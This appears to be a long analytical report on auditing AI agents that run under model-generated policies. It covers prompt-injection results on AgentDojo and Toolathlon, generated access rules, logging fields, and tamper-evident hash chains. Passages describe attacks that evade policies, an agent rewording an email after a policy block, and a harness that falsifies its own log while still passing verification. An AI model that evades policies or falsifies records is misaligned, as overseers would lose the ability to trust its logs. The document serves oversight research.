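The AgentDojo figures come from 949 combinations of task and attack per model, while the Toolathlon sample had only 40, so its differences between models may not be reliable. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of all 212 Toolathlon attacks, and the tool list ruled out 32.4%. The Toolathlon rates are lower because the researchers chose attacks that misuse the same tools the task needs, and a list of permitted tools does little to stop those.

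An auditor could apply the same method to a policy from a real case to find out what the agent could have done, even if nothing went wrong. She would first have to decide which outcomes count as harmful, and the search would cover only those. Finding a permitted sequence that causes harm would prove that the policy was too loose, but finding none would not prove that the policy was tight enough, because the search may have missed one.

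### Errors in the policies

Most of the attacks that Sapien's policies failed to rule out depended on the meaning of a text, which ordinary code cannot judge. These made up 82.1% of the failures on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon. Usually the harmful part was what the agent wrote, such as the contents of a file it had permission to edit. One AgentDojo attack succeeds if the agent includes a certain sentence in its final answer to the user. That involves no tool call, so no policy of this kind could prevent it. This attack alone accounted for 36% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo.

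In other cases the generator could have written a tighter policy but did not. These cases account for 16% of the failures on Toolathlon and 1.8% on AgentDojo. Some policies named the right folder but not the file, so the agent could have changed other files there. One specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but did not restrict the new recipient. In another, the generator got a parameter's name wrong, so the constraint applied to nothing. The remaining 16.1% on AgentDojo came from policies that let the agent read too freely.

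A mistake like the misnamed parameter is hard for an auditor to notice because the policy looks complete and runs without an error. Similar mistakes may be common in other kinds of generated rules. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that wrote rules on who may access a record. When a rule was supposed to depend on who owned the record, the model left out that condition 60% of the time.

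Sapien's policies can also be too strict. In one task, the user's request named the "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury", so the program blocked a legitimate action. On Toolathlon, the agent recovered from 84% of blocked calls within one retry. On AgentDojo, it recovered from only 17 of 54, mostly because the policy had blocked the action the user wanted and there was no other way to do it. These errors show up as blocked calls, whereas a policy that is too loose may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

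Researchers have paid little attention to errors of either kind. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey from July, found that none of the enforcement papers it covered studied what happens when the policy is wrong. Tiffany and colleagues have begun to study this by counting errors, but they do not guarantee that a policy matches the request. Most systems that translate ordinary language into policies lack such a guarantee, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). Some researchers are now trying to prove that policies match requests.

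### Permission and suitability

An enforced policy gives an auditor much stronger evidence of what the agent did than the advisory notes in the last section. If the policy forbade an action and the program checked every call, the agent did not take that action, regardless of how well the model follows instructions. Enforcement does not show whether the policy was right for the task.

The bank's generator could fail to account for the customer's illness in a policy as easily as in advice. If the policy forbade new credit and permitted no other action, the program would block the agent from referring her to the specialist team, and the records would show that the agent had fully complied with its policy.

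A vague request makes suitability even harder to judge. If a user asks the agent to reply to Bob and the inbox has emails from two Bobs, Sapien's policy permits a reply to either. Tiffany and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that a future version could ask the user which Bob to reply to. For now, an auditor would find that a reply to the wrong Bob was within the policy, and could not tell from the policy which Bob the user meant.

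### From human-verifiable to unaudited policies

Tsai and Bagdasarian described Conseca's policies as "human-verifiable". A developer could ask the user to approve each policy before the agent started work, and the user, the developer or a trusted third party could audit the stored policies later. But they conceded that generated policies were "less auditable" than ones experts write by hand, and the talk listed whether anyone could trust generated policies as an open question.

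*Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (May 2026), which Tsai and Zhang wrote with Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, argued that policies written on the spot were not good enough, because a generator has to guess what a task will involve and nobody tests the result. For example, if Bob recommends a hotel by email and puts the booking details in a linked document, a policy like Conseca's cannot grant access to the document afterwards. The paper proposed that AI agents design and test a shared library of workflows, each covering a common kind of task. Each workflow would have a version history, and expert developers could review and approve it before anyone used it. This would restore much of what an auditor has with a fixed rule.

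Five months later, Tiffany and colleagues wrote that their results suggested models could provide strong protection "without humans writing or auditing policies". Sapien solves the problem of the linked document, because the generator can leave a gap and fill it later. But nobody tests or approves its policies before they take effect. The model drafts a policy with a rationale, and a second call to the model checks the draft against a checklist and corrects it. The system then shows both to the agent to help it plan. It also notifies the agent when it blocks a call, to avoid burdening the user.

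The three papers share some but not all of their authors, and Sapien's design would allow an operator to store its policies for an auditor. There are also practical reasons for the change. A person who had to approve a page of Python before every task would soon stop reading it. Human review also would not have prevented most of the attacks that succeeded in the tests, because they depended on what the agent wrote, which the policy could not fully control. But a reviewer might well have spotted the wrong folder or the missing recipient. And the tests measured protection against attacks whose goals the researchers knew in advance. That is weak support for giving up audits of policies written for real users, because nobody knows in advance what their attackers will try to do.

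One alternative is to have people approve the outer limits and leave the details to a model. *ActGov* (2026) moves the generated policies themselves to the development stage, where developers can verify them before deployment. In *Trident*, an administrator writes a *root policy* for a whole workplace, and a model writes a narrower one for each task. Before the task starts, a program checks that

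A(P₀) ⊆ A(P_ceiling) ⊆ A(P_root)

where A(P) is the set of calls a policy allows, P₀ is the policy in force when the task starts and P_ceiling is the most that the task should need. The model writes both of these. The user can approve a single call beyond the ceiling, but not even she can approve one that the root policy forbids.

The root policy made little difference to security in the tests. With GPT-4.1 and a tester who granted every request, attacks succeeded in 4.1% of runs with the hand-written root policies and 5.8% with generic ones. The root policy would help an auditor more, because she could read one document that a named person wrote and know that no task had gone beyond it. But a root policy has to cover every task in the workplace, so it is broad. The paper's example would let an agent share a list of colleagues' dietary and access needs with the whole company. Whether the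 agent could do so in a particular task would still depend on the policy the model wrote for that task.

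## What can be reviewed before the system runs

A person writes the root policy in *Trident* before any task starts, so colleagues can read it, argue about it and approve it. Any fixed rule can be reviewed this way, and some rules get a great deal of scrutiny. According to OpenAI's March 2026 account of its Model Spec, anyone at the company can comment on the document or propose a change, and staff from research, legal, policy and other teams approve the final wording. Publication also lets outsiders object to specific lines. Mowshowitz, for example, noticed that the October 2026 revision had moved the instruction to control and communicate side effects from the top level of authority, which users and developers cannot override, to a level that a user can override explicitly. He disliked the change, though he also passed on an AI model's opinion that it made no practical difference.

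The reviewer learns more from the standing prompt when its wording is specific. OpenAI aims to write rules specific enough that one person can answer a realistic prompt and another can tell whether the answer follows the rule. "Refer any customer who mentions an illness to the specialist team" meets that standard. "Write guidance suited to the customer's circumstances" does not, because two compliance officers could both approve it while expecting quite different guidance. The bank can add more instructions like the first, each of which gives the reviewer more to check and leaves the generator less to decide.

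The bank could also hold back each piece of guidance until somebody had read it. At one minute each, reading the guidance for a million cases a day would take about 16,700 hours, or more than 2,000 people working eight-hour days. In practice, reviewers would have to rely on a sample.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the bank runs 3,000 trial customers through the generator, and its experts find nothing wrong with any of the guidance. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

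(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a generator passes all 3,000 test cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 0.1%. A generator that gets one case in 1,000 wrong would still have a 5% chance of passing them all. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that.

| Tests, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this still permits, in a million cases |
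|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

One bad result among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%. These figures are much tighter than the margin Huang and colleagues proposed for GuardAdvisor, which is 2.5 percentage points for 3,000 cases, because their formula must hold for any observed failure rate. A test with no failures allows a more exact calculation.

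The rate of bad guidance among unusual customers can also be much higher than the overall rate. If one customer in 500 has missed payments and mentions an illness, a random sample of 3,000 will include about six of them. If all six get good guidance, the upper bound on the rate of bad guidance for that group is still 39%. On a day with a million cases, 2,000 such customers would write in, and nearly 800 of them could get bad guidance without contradicting the test. The bank could test 3,000 ill customers in arrears, and if all the results were good, the upper bound would fall to about two customers a day. But it can only do this for groups somebody has thought of. The bank wanted a generator because it could not foresee every situation, and the test set is least likely to include the situations nobody foresaw.

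The calculation also holds only if live customers resemble the trial ones and the bank leaves the generator and its prompt unchanged. After a change to either, the old sample is evidence only about the previous system. The experts have to recognise bad guidance too, and if they notice only half of it, the upper bound doubles. The calculation does not cover someone trying to cheat the bank, who will keep rewording a message until the generator makes a mistake.

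### Rules, standards and machine-made directives

Legal scholars have long debated a similar choice, between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by when they get their content. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, a court decides what it requires afterwards, when judging a particular driver. A rule takes more work to write because somebody has to study the problem first. A standard takes more work each time someone uses it, since drivers have to guess what a court will think and the court then has to decide. People are also more likely to comply with a rule, because they can more easily find out what it requires.

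The choice therefore depends a good deal on how often the question comes up. If a rule costs an extra R to write, and each case costs an extra s to decide under a standard, the rule is cheaper once the number of cases n is large enough that

n × s > R

Suppose the bank spends £20,000 of staff time agreeing its arrears rule, and an employee who judged each case from scratch would cost £2 more per customer. The rule pays for itself after 10,000 customers. If a generator can judge a case for a fifth of a penny, the rule pays for itself only after ten million customers, so the economic argument for having one is much weaker unless the bank handles a very large number of cases. But this leaves out the cost of review, since a reviewer reads a rule once but has to read new guidance for every case.

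Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is, which weakens the argument for version B. People often complain that rules cover too much or too little, but that may be because the rules are short, and lawmakers can write long ones in advance. The bank could write "no new credit after two missed payments, and refer the customer to the specialist team if she mentions illness, bereavement or the loss of a job". Our customer would then get much the same answer as in version B, and a compliance officer would have approved the rule beforehand. The generator has an advantage only in circumstances that nobody thought to list.

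For the acting model, generated guidance resembles a rule because the model has the text before it replies. But the reviewer and the customer cannot know what the guidance will require until the case arises, so for them it is closer to a standard.

*The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2017) predicted that technology would remove the need to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into a "vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". Each citizen would receive the command that fitted her situation, called a *micro-directive*. For example, a computer might work out a speed limit for the road, the weather and the time of day, and display it on a driver's dashboard. She would know exactly what to do, as with a rule, and the limit would suit the circumstances, as with a standard.

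The driver would see her own limit on her dashboard, but this would not give the public notice of the law. A local newspaper can report that the limit outside a school is too high, and residents can ask the council to lower it. They would struggle to do this with a million separate limits that each last a few seconds. In version B, the customer gets even less notice than the driver, because the bank sends the directive to the acting model and the customer sees only the reply.

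Equal treatment is also harder to check. Two customers with the same payment record can compare their treatment with a published rule and see whether the bank applied it to both. Under version B, one may get a referral and the other a plain refusal, and neither will learn that the guidance differed. The difference may be justified, since many people would call it unfair to treat a customer in hospital exactly like one who ignored her bills, as a fixed rule does. But it may also come from spelling, a name, or chance. In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to generate access policies several times for the same function. Even with the randomness setting at zero, the average similarity was about 0.76, where 1 would mean identical policies. The policies were more alike in structure (0.91) than in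 meaning (0.60).

A reviewer can test for some kinds of unfairness in advance by sending the generator pairs of messages that differ only in the customer's name, or in how well the customer writes, and comparing the guidance. This would catch the kinds of unfairness she thought to test for.

### What developers say about rules and judgment

Model developers also choose between fixed rules and judgment when they describe how a model should behave. In the January 2026 text of Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues write that clear rules let people see in advance what is required and predict the result, and make violations easier to identify. They add that rules don't require trusting the good sense of whoever follows them, and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly.

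Version B loses most of this. The bank has to rely on the generator to produce sound guidance, and a customer who discovers that certain phrases lead to more lenient guidance can use them even if they are untrue.

Askell and colleagues prefer judgment in most cases because rules fail to anticipate situations and can do harm when followed rigidly. They also worry about what a model learns from an unexplained rule. A model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't serve the person, may learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Ideally, they want Claude to understand its situation so well that it could construct any rules they might write. A good generator would do much the same, but a reviewer could not read those rules before the system runs.

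Claude's constitution still favors rules when errors are severe enough that predictability and evaluation become critical, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. It also has a short list of *hard constraints*, things Claude should never do, whatever the argument for them. The bank could use the same three tests to decide which of its own instructions should be fixed rules. Lending meets at least the manipulation test, because customers would soon learn to mention an illness if doing so helped them get credit. The tone of a reply meets none of the tests, so the bank could reasonably leave it to a generator.

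OpenAI's October 2026 revision of the Model Spec looks like a move in the same direction. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values and wants models to understand human intentions and values as well as specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company retired most of the detailed guidance on style and added a section on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what people want. The revision keeps firm safety boundaries and the *chain of command*, which determines whose instructions prevail in a conflict.

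Mowshowitz thinks the change is smaller than it looks, because the five values are still principles and rules of action, whereas the Claude constitution emphasizes character. He thinks the gap between the two companies' documents has, if anything, widened. His main new criticism is that many of the examples OpenAI added to show how the principles apply are too obvious to teach a model or a reader what to do in a hard case. This matters for advance review because, as values replace rules, reviewers depend more on the examples to understand what the values require.

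In its March account, OpenAI argued for keeping explicit rules even as models become more capable. A clever model can work out a mathematical answer, but intelligence doesn't settle which trade-offs to make between values. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate what a model should refuse, and the model would make all those decisions. Published rules also force the company to make any change explicit. A generator with a vague standing prompt has the weakness OpenAI describes, because even if it decides well, nobody has to announce when its decisions change.

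The companies also write for different readers. OpenAI says the Model Spec is primarily for people, while Askell and colleagues wrote the constitution mainly for Claude and preferred precision to accessibility. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), nevertheless stresses that the constitution explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them. Those reasons help human reviewers as well as the model, because reviewers can use them to judge whether an instruction still serves its purpose.

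### Published rules and actual behaviour

Reviewing a published rule in advance is useful only if the rule affects what models do, and, as developers admit, such rules have never fully determined model behaviour. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, so some of the text deliberately does not match how those models behave. OpenAI says models may also depart from the Spec because training can teach them something that conflicts with it, training can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. In October, according to Newsroom America, the company still said that its models did not fully reflect the Spec.

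Reading the rules does not show how closely a model will follow them. GPT-4.1 scored 79% for compliance in *SpecEval*, a figure nobody would have predicted from the rules alone. The score probably understates how well the model follows the rules in ordinary use, because the prompts deliberately probed each statement. OpenAI has since released its own test suite, which tries to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI interprets the results as a broad improvement over time, but attributes a small part of the difference to testing older models against newer rules. The text in use may also differ from the text that people approved, as Grok's obsolete instructions did.

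A bank that approves the rule "no new credit after two missed payments" and gives it to a model still has to test whether the model obeys it. If a sample of 3,000 final replies contains no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.1%, whether the replies come from version A or version B. The objection is correct on this point, and approving a text in advance is much weaker evidence about behaviour than it may appear.

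But version B still needs a separate standard for good replies, and its testers have to trace each bad one to the guidance or to the acting model. If g is the share of cases with bad guidance, and d is the share in which the acting model departs from good guidance, then

share of bad replies ≤ g + d

If testers took separate samples of 3,000 for g and d and found no failures in either, they could only put the total below 0.2%, and with about 90% confidence instead of 95%. For version A, a compliance officer can find many faults in the rule by reading it, and the testers need a sample only to check whether the model obeys it.

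The objection is weakest where a program applies the rule. A reviewer who has read the rule and checked the code knows what will happen in every case the program handles, which she could not learn from any sample of generated guidance.

### Fixed limits around generated guidance

The bank can therefore keep a few fixed rules, enforce them with a program, and let the generator work within them. The failure rate stays the same, but the failures do less damage. Suppose the generator gets 1,000 cases a day wrong. Without limits, some of those customers might get loans they cannot repay. A program that blocks new credit lines prevents this, and the worst remaining errors may be a cold reply or a missing referral. The bank might reasonably accept an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of those errors, though it would not accept that bound for lending errors.

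A limit of this kind has to cover every way the harm could happen. The program can stop the assistant from opening a credit line, but it cannot stop the acting model from telling a customer that her overdraft limit has gone up. Air Canada's chatbot only offered refunds in words, and the airline was held responsible for them. The bank would need a second check on the text of replies, and a model would probably have to do it.

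Limits also tend to be prohibitions, but much of what can go wrong in version B is an omission. No ban would have helped a customer whose guidance failed to mention her illness. The bank could also set minimum requirements. For example, a program could add the specialist team's telephone number to every reply to a customer in arrears, whatever the guidance said. A few customers would get a number they did not need, but the reviewer could be certain that every such reply included it.

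The wording of a limit matters more than that of ordinary guidance because a limit applies to everyone and the generator cannot soften it. Someone must answer the compliance officer's question about whether a larger overdraft counts as new credit before a programmer can write the code that checks the limit. This is useful because a generator would have answered the question separately for each customer, perhaps in different ways.

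Tighter limits let a reviewer approve more in advance but leave the generator less room to adapt. The tightest limits are equivalent to version A. A reviewer learns little about any particular case from very broad limits, such as *Trident*'s root policies for a whole workplace. A sensible starting point is the few instructions that meet Askell and colleagues' tests for using rules.

### Policies written and reviewed in development

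Gong and colleagues' CSAgent protects agents that operate apps and files on a user's computer or phone. A model writes the policies while developers are building the app, and the developers can read and correct them before anyone uses them.

The model starts with the documentation for each function in the app, or with its source code if there is no documentation. It classes the function as harmless, safe under certain conditions, or dangerous. Dangerous functions, such as resetting the system, require special handling like a confirmation from the user. For each function that is safe only under conditions, the model predicts the *intents* a user might have when asking for it and writes a separate policy for each. The paper's example for deleting a file has three:

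| Predicted intent | Conditions for deleting the file |
|---|---|
| Clean up temporary files | The file is in a designated temporary folder and is old enough |
| Remove a specific file | The user's request mentions the file, and the system does not depend on it |
| Organise files in bulk | The files are confirmed duplicates or out of date, and a recent backup exists |

This set of policies closely resembles the catalogue that Casey and Niblett imagined, but for a single app instead of a whole legal system. Some of the objections to their catalogue don't apply to this one. Every user has the same policies, so a developer who finds a mistake can correct it for everyone. Anyone with the file can read the policies before the agent acts. The developers can use a slower and more capable model to write the policies, since no user is waiting.

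In tests on three sets of tasks, CSAgent blocked more than 99.36% of attacks, added 6.83% to response times on average, and lowered the agent's usefulness by 9.33%. That loss of usefulness is at least part of the downside of deciding in advance, because the agent sometimes needs to do something that the policies do not allow.

While the system runs, a model still reads the user's request and selects the intent that applies, and the program then enforces the matching policy. The reviewer has approved each policy but not the choice between them. A similar system at the bank might have one policy for requests for more credit and another for customers who report hardship. Our customer asked for more credit and reported hardship in the same message. When several intents match, CSAgent uses the one whose description is most similar to the user's request, so a system like it could apply the credit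 policy and ignore her illness because she wrote more about the overdraft.

If the model chooses the wrong policy, the harm is limited because the agent is still under a policy that a developer had the chance to read. A reviewer can estimate the worst outcome by reading all the policies for a function together. This protection is incomplete because the program relies on facts the model extracts from the request, such as whether the user mentioned a file, and because the system can ask the user whether to allow an action the program has blocked.

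The catalogue may also be incomplete, because a model predicted the intents and a reviewer who checks each entry may not notice that one is missing. CSAgent has a fallback for requests that match no intent, and it logs them so that developers can add policies later. It also logs cases where users overrule a block, because the policy may be too strict. Gong and colleagues accept that nobody can write a complete and correct set of policies, and compare the task to writing software without bugs. Checking the policies by hand takes a lot of work from experts who know both the app and its security. CSAgent makes review possible, but a developer under pressure could ship the model's policy file without reading it. The app's users would then be little better off than with policies generated on the spot.

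### A lasting list of generated rules

*CSAgent* needs functions with definite conditions, and conversations are less structured. *Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) aims to cover conversations with a lasting set of written rules that a model produces from examples. The researchers gave the system 100 conversations that people had labelled harmful or safe. The model wrote an initial set of rules, simulated further conversations to test them, and compared the results with the labels. It broadened rules that missed something harmful, narrowed ones that raised false alarms, deleted those that never applied and merged those that overlapped. If a revision lowered the overall score, the system went back to the best earlier set.

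The model began with 23 rules and ended with six. The F1 score rose from 82% to 93% on the training conversations and was 91% on 652 new ones. On those new conversations, Llama Guard 3 scored 66% and NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit in which developers write the rules, scored 87%. The process took 46 minutes and cost about $20.

A reviewer can read six rules, but merging made each one longer and broader. One covers theft, harassment, drug use, risky activities, misleading clients and unauthorised activities in prisons. The prison clause looks like a leftover from a few training conversations, and a human editor would probably question it. The rule also applies to replies with "insufficient discouragement" of illegal acts. A model has to decide each time what is sufficient, so the reviewer would be approving something closer to what Kaplow calls a standard than to what he calls a rule.

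Half of the 652 test conversations were harmful, a far higher share than is normal for most services. With the same detection and false alarm rates, a service where one conversation in 100 is harmful would get about 11 false alarms for each correct alarm.

The list also changes after launch. Lattice compares its rules with a general safety check on live conversations to find cases that only the general check flags. It then generates attacks based on those cases and rewrites the rules to stop them. In one trial on 100 conversations about ethics, it found eight gaps, wrote 24 test cases and made five changes, and the score rose from 86% to 93%. No person supervised this, and the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the rules, generated the attacks and ran the tests.

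An auditor who had approved the original six rules would then be looking at a document that no longer governed the system. The automatic safeguard rejects any change that lowers the overall score, but a change that fixes five common mistakes and introduces one serious one can pass. Broadhurst and colleagues acknowledge that automated refinement raises questions for regulated fields that require audit trails, and suggest that future versions involve humans in high-stakes decisions.

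The remedy looks fairly easy. Unlike version B's guidance, Lattice's rules persist between conversations, so the operator can save each version and see exactly what changed. Five changes are few enough for a person to read. A bank could let the system propose them and require a compliance officer to approve each one before it took effect. The bank would respond to new threats more slowly, but it would have a record of who approved each rule in force and when.

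That officer should know how models tend to get such changes wrong. Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues asked eight model variants to correct a rule for a self-driving system (*Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, April 2026). The rule was supposed to identify conditions in which the car would keep to its lane, but it disagreed with the outcome in 27 of 198 simulated drives. All eight variants produced a rule that matched the outcome in all 198.

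The corrected rules varied widely in quality. The models tended to tighten limits and add conditions that the stated operating conditions did not support. One changed a requirement that a value be above 0 to a requirement that it be between 0 and 8. A change like this looks cautious, so a reviewer may be inclined to approve it. At the bank, the equivalent would be a revision that refused new credit after one missed payment, or to anyone who mentioned being ill. She would not have seen the problem in the test results, because every rule had a perfect score on the drives that the models had used to write it.

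A reviewer could not have relied on the models' explanations to spot invalid conditions. Experts rated each model's explanation and checked whether each condition in its rule was valid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the top score for its explanation, 1.0, and the lowest reported score for validity, 0.2. GPT-5 in its thinking mode scored only 0.5 for its explanation, but all the conditions in its rule were valid and it changed very little of the rule. The study covered one rule for one driving system, and Gaaloul and colleagues call it preliminary, so it is weak evidence for choosing a model. Newer models may also do better.

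Gaaloul and colleagues recommend that reviewers check any new or tighter limit against the stated operating conditions. They also recommend sending back a revision that moves a threshold a long way or adds a variable, however convincing the explanation. Reviewers can spot some faults with common sense alone. In the paper's illustrative example, a rule treats driving as safe when the vehicle in front is less than 5 units away, and the model corrects this to less than 4.1. The new rule fits the example's data, but it implies that being closer is safer, which any driver would question.

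## What must be logged to reconstruct a case

Advance review stops when the system goes live, and anyone investigating a complaint after that depends on what the system stored about the case. Version A of the bank's assistant needs to store little. An investigator can use the rule set's version number to find the rule, the customer's message and payment record to check whether it applied, and the reply to check whether the acting model followed it.

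She needs more if the model disobeyed and she wants to know why. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose assistant recommends a mortgage that the underwriters later call unsuitable. The bank has to find out which version of the model was live, which prompt templates and generation settings it used, and who approved the release or any emergency fix. In many organisations, this information is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and emails. The bank can still keep a single copy of it and put a version number in every record, because it made these choices once for many customers. It cannot do this with guidance that a generator wrote for one customer.

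### The extra fields for generated guidance

The most important addition to the log is the full text of the guidance. A label such as "vulnerable customer" would not show whether the generator had also ruled out new credit. Logging systems designed for fixed policies can omit this text. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system for AI agents that records which version of a policy each action was checked against. This works if the policy is stored somewhere, but a generated policy is stored only if the log includes it.

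The record must also include the version of the generator and of its standing prompt. If the guidance was bad, the investigator can look for other customers who wrote in under the same version and check whether the bank's instructions caused the mistake.

She also has to know what information the generator received. If the guidance didn't take an illness into account, the generator may have failed to use that information, or the software may have cut off the end of a long message that mentioned it. She also needs the account record as it stood at the time, since the customer may have paid her arrears a week later. Bindschaedler and colleagues save space by storing a *hash* of each document the agent consulted. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a text, and changing one character of the text gives a completely different hash. It can confirm that a document produced later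 is the one the agent read, but nobody can turn it back into the document, so it is of little use if the bank has overwritten the old account record.

Sampling settings control how random a model's word choices are, and an investigator needs them to attempt a replay. She also needs the results of tool calls, because the guidance may have been sensible given a wrong answer from the bank's database. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action.

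Some systems rewrite the guidance during a task, as Sapien does when it fills a gap in a policy. The log must then include every version with a timestamp, the text that prompted the change and the actions taken under that version, because the last version may be looser than the one in force when the agent acted.

The log has a separate field for the exact prompt the acting model received, because the software that assembles the prompt can leave the guidance out. Without the prompt, an investigator who has the guidance and a bad reply cannot tell whether the acting model failed to follow the guidance or never received it.

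The last field is the final action, with its details. A draft standard from the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, lists seven minimum fields for agents' audit records. Zhao and colleagues point out that these include the action requested but not its arguments, such as the recipient of an email, so a log that met the minimum might not show which Bob got the reply. The log should also include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, fails a policy check, rewords the email and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the log has only the second email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent was getting round the policy.

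Developers get conflicting advice about whether to log a model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends logging it, including the plans an agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it differs between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Logging it is less necessary in Version B than in most systems, because the guidance is already a written step between the message and the reply. The bank should still keep the generator's rationale, labelled as the generator's own statement.

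### A record for the bank's customer

A complete record for the customer who asked for a larger overdraft might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Case 48213, 14 September 2026, 10:14:07 |
| Customer's message | Full text: two missed loan payments, ill since the spring, asks for a larger overdraft |
| Generator | Model version 3.2, standing prompt version 17 |
| Other context the generator saw | Account record at 10:14:07, with the July and August payments missed |
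| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2, seed 90417 |
| Guidance | "Treat as vulnerable, offer no new credit, refer to specialist" |
| Rationale | "Customer reports a long illness and is in arrears" |
| Tool results | Specialist team's calendar: open until 17:00 |
| Changes to the guidance | None |
| What the acting model received | Model version 5.1; full prompt, with standing rules version 12, then the guidance, then the message |
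| Final action | Full text of the reply, sent at 10:14:11; referral offered; no change to the account; no blocked attempts |

Suppose the reply had refused the overdraft without offering a referral. The investigator could work down the table to find where the referral was lost. The generator's input mentioned the customer's illness, its guidance included a referral, and the guidance was in the prompt, so the fault would lie with the acting model. If the guidance had been missing from the prompt, she would look at the software instead.

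The word "none" is there because, as Nian and colleagues warn, a log with nothing about a step may mean either that the step never happened or that nobody recorded it.

### The cost of storing and reading records

Suppose the bank's service handles a million cases a day and keeps each record for six months (183 days), though the law sets a minimum retention period for some systems. A record like the one above might take up 8 KB with version numbers in place of the shared texts, or 200 KB with every document the models read.

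1,000,000 × 8 KB × 183 ≈ 1.5 TB

1,000,000 × 200 KB × 183 ≈ 37 TB

If storage costs 2p per gigabyte per month, the larger archive costs about £730 a month. Now suppose that people read 1% of the cases at two minutes each:

10,000 × 2 minutes ≈ 333 hours a day

Reading one day's sample takes about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. At £25 an hour, that costs £8,300, more than storing the full archive for 11 months. Human review would still cost about ten times as much as storage even if the bank kept three copies of the archive and paid ten times as much to store each one.

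Two minutes is also optimistic. A reviewer can read about 500 words in that time, which would probably cover the message, the guidance and the reply. The full 200 KB would be more than 30,000 words and take over two hours to read, so reviewers would have to skip the rest of the record unless something looked wrong.

The bank would save very little money by leaving out the context, and it could lose the evidence that explains a mistake. Data protection law may be a better reason to leave some of it out, because the law limits how much personal information the bank may keep and for how long. The bank can reduce how much people have to read by having a program search every record and choose which cases they see.

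### Three entries in a hash chain

A stored record is useful evidence only if nobody has changed it since. Engineers usually protect a log with a *hash chain*, in which each entry carries the hash of the one before. Suppose entry 1 is the guidance for our customer, entry 2 is the reply to her, and entry 3 is the guidance for the next customer. If H is the function that calculates a hash, then

h₁ = H(entry 1)

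h₂ = H(entry 2 ∥ h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3 ∥ h₂)

The bank deposits h₃ with an outside party, such as its external auditor, at the end of the day. This *digest* is a few dozen characters long and reveals nothing about the customers. But h₃ depends on h₂, which depends on h₁, so changing the content or order of the three entries would change h₃. Anyone with the log can recalculate the hashes and compare the last one with the auditor's copy.

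| What somebody does | Hash chain alone | With h₃ held outside the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Edits entry 1 and leaves the hashes as they are | Detected | Detected |
| Edits entry 1 and recalculates every hash | Missed | Detected |
| Deletes entry 3 | Missed | Detected |
| Writes a false entry 2 in the first place | Missed | Missed |
| Never logs a fourth event | Missed | Missed |

The second row shows why the bank has to deposit the digest with someone else. A bank that controls the whole log can rewrite entries and produce a new chain that looks valid. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about append-only logs, which are supposed to accept new entries but not changes to old ones. Outsiders still have to trust an operator that runs its own log.

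The outside copy protects entries only after the bank deposits the digest. If a manager hears about a complaint at noon and the bank deposits its digest at midnight, he has 12 hours to alter that day's entries. More frequent deposits shorten this period and cost little. Bindschaedler and colleagues deposited a digest on a public blockchain after every 100 events, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. At that rate, a million events a day would cost $23 a day. Their system also adds 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds per event. They argue that a blockchain is worth using only when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on somebody to hold the digest. The bank and its auditor could use a commercial timestamping service instead.

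The design also stores each entry's contents separately from the chain and encrypts them with their own key. The bank could then decrypt three disputed cases for an auditor without revealing what thousands of other customers had written about their health or debts.

### Events that never reach the log

The last two rows of the table describe events missing from the log, a more serious problem than tampering. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system, which protects the events it receives but cannot ensure that it receives them all. Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels, from none to digitally signed, but even a signed log can omit events.

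*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents. A coding agent runs inside a *harness*, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools and usually also writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness and then made the harness falsify its own log. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

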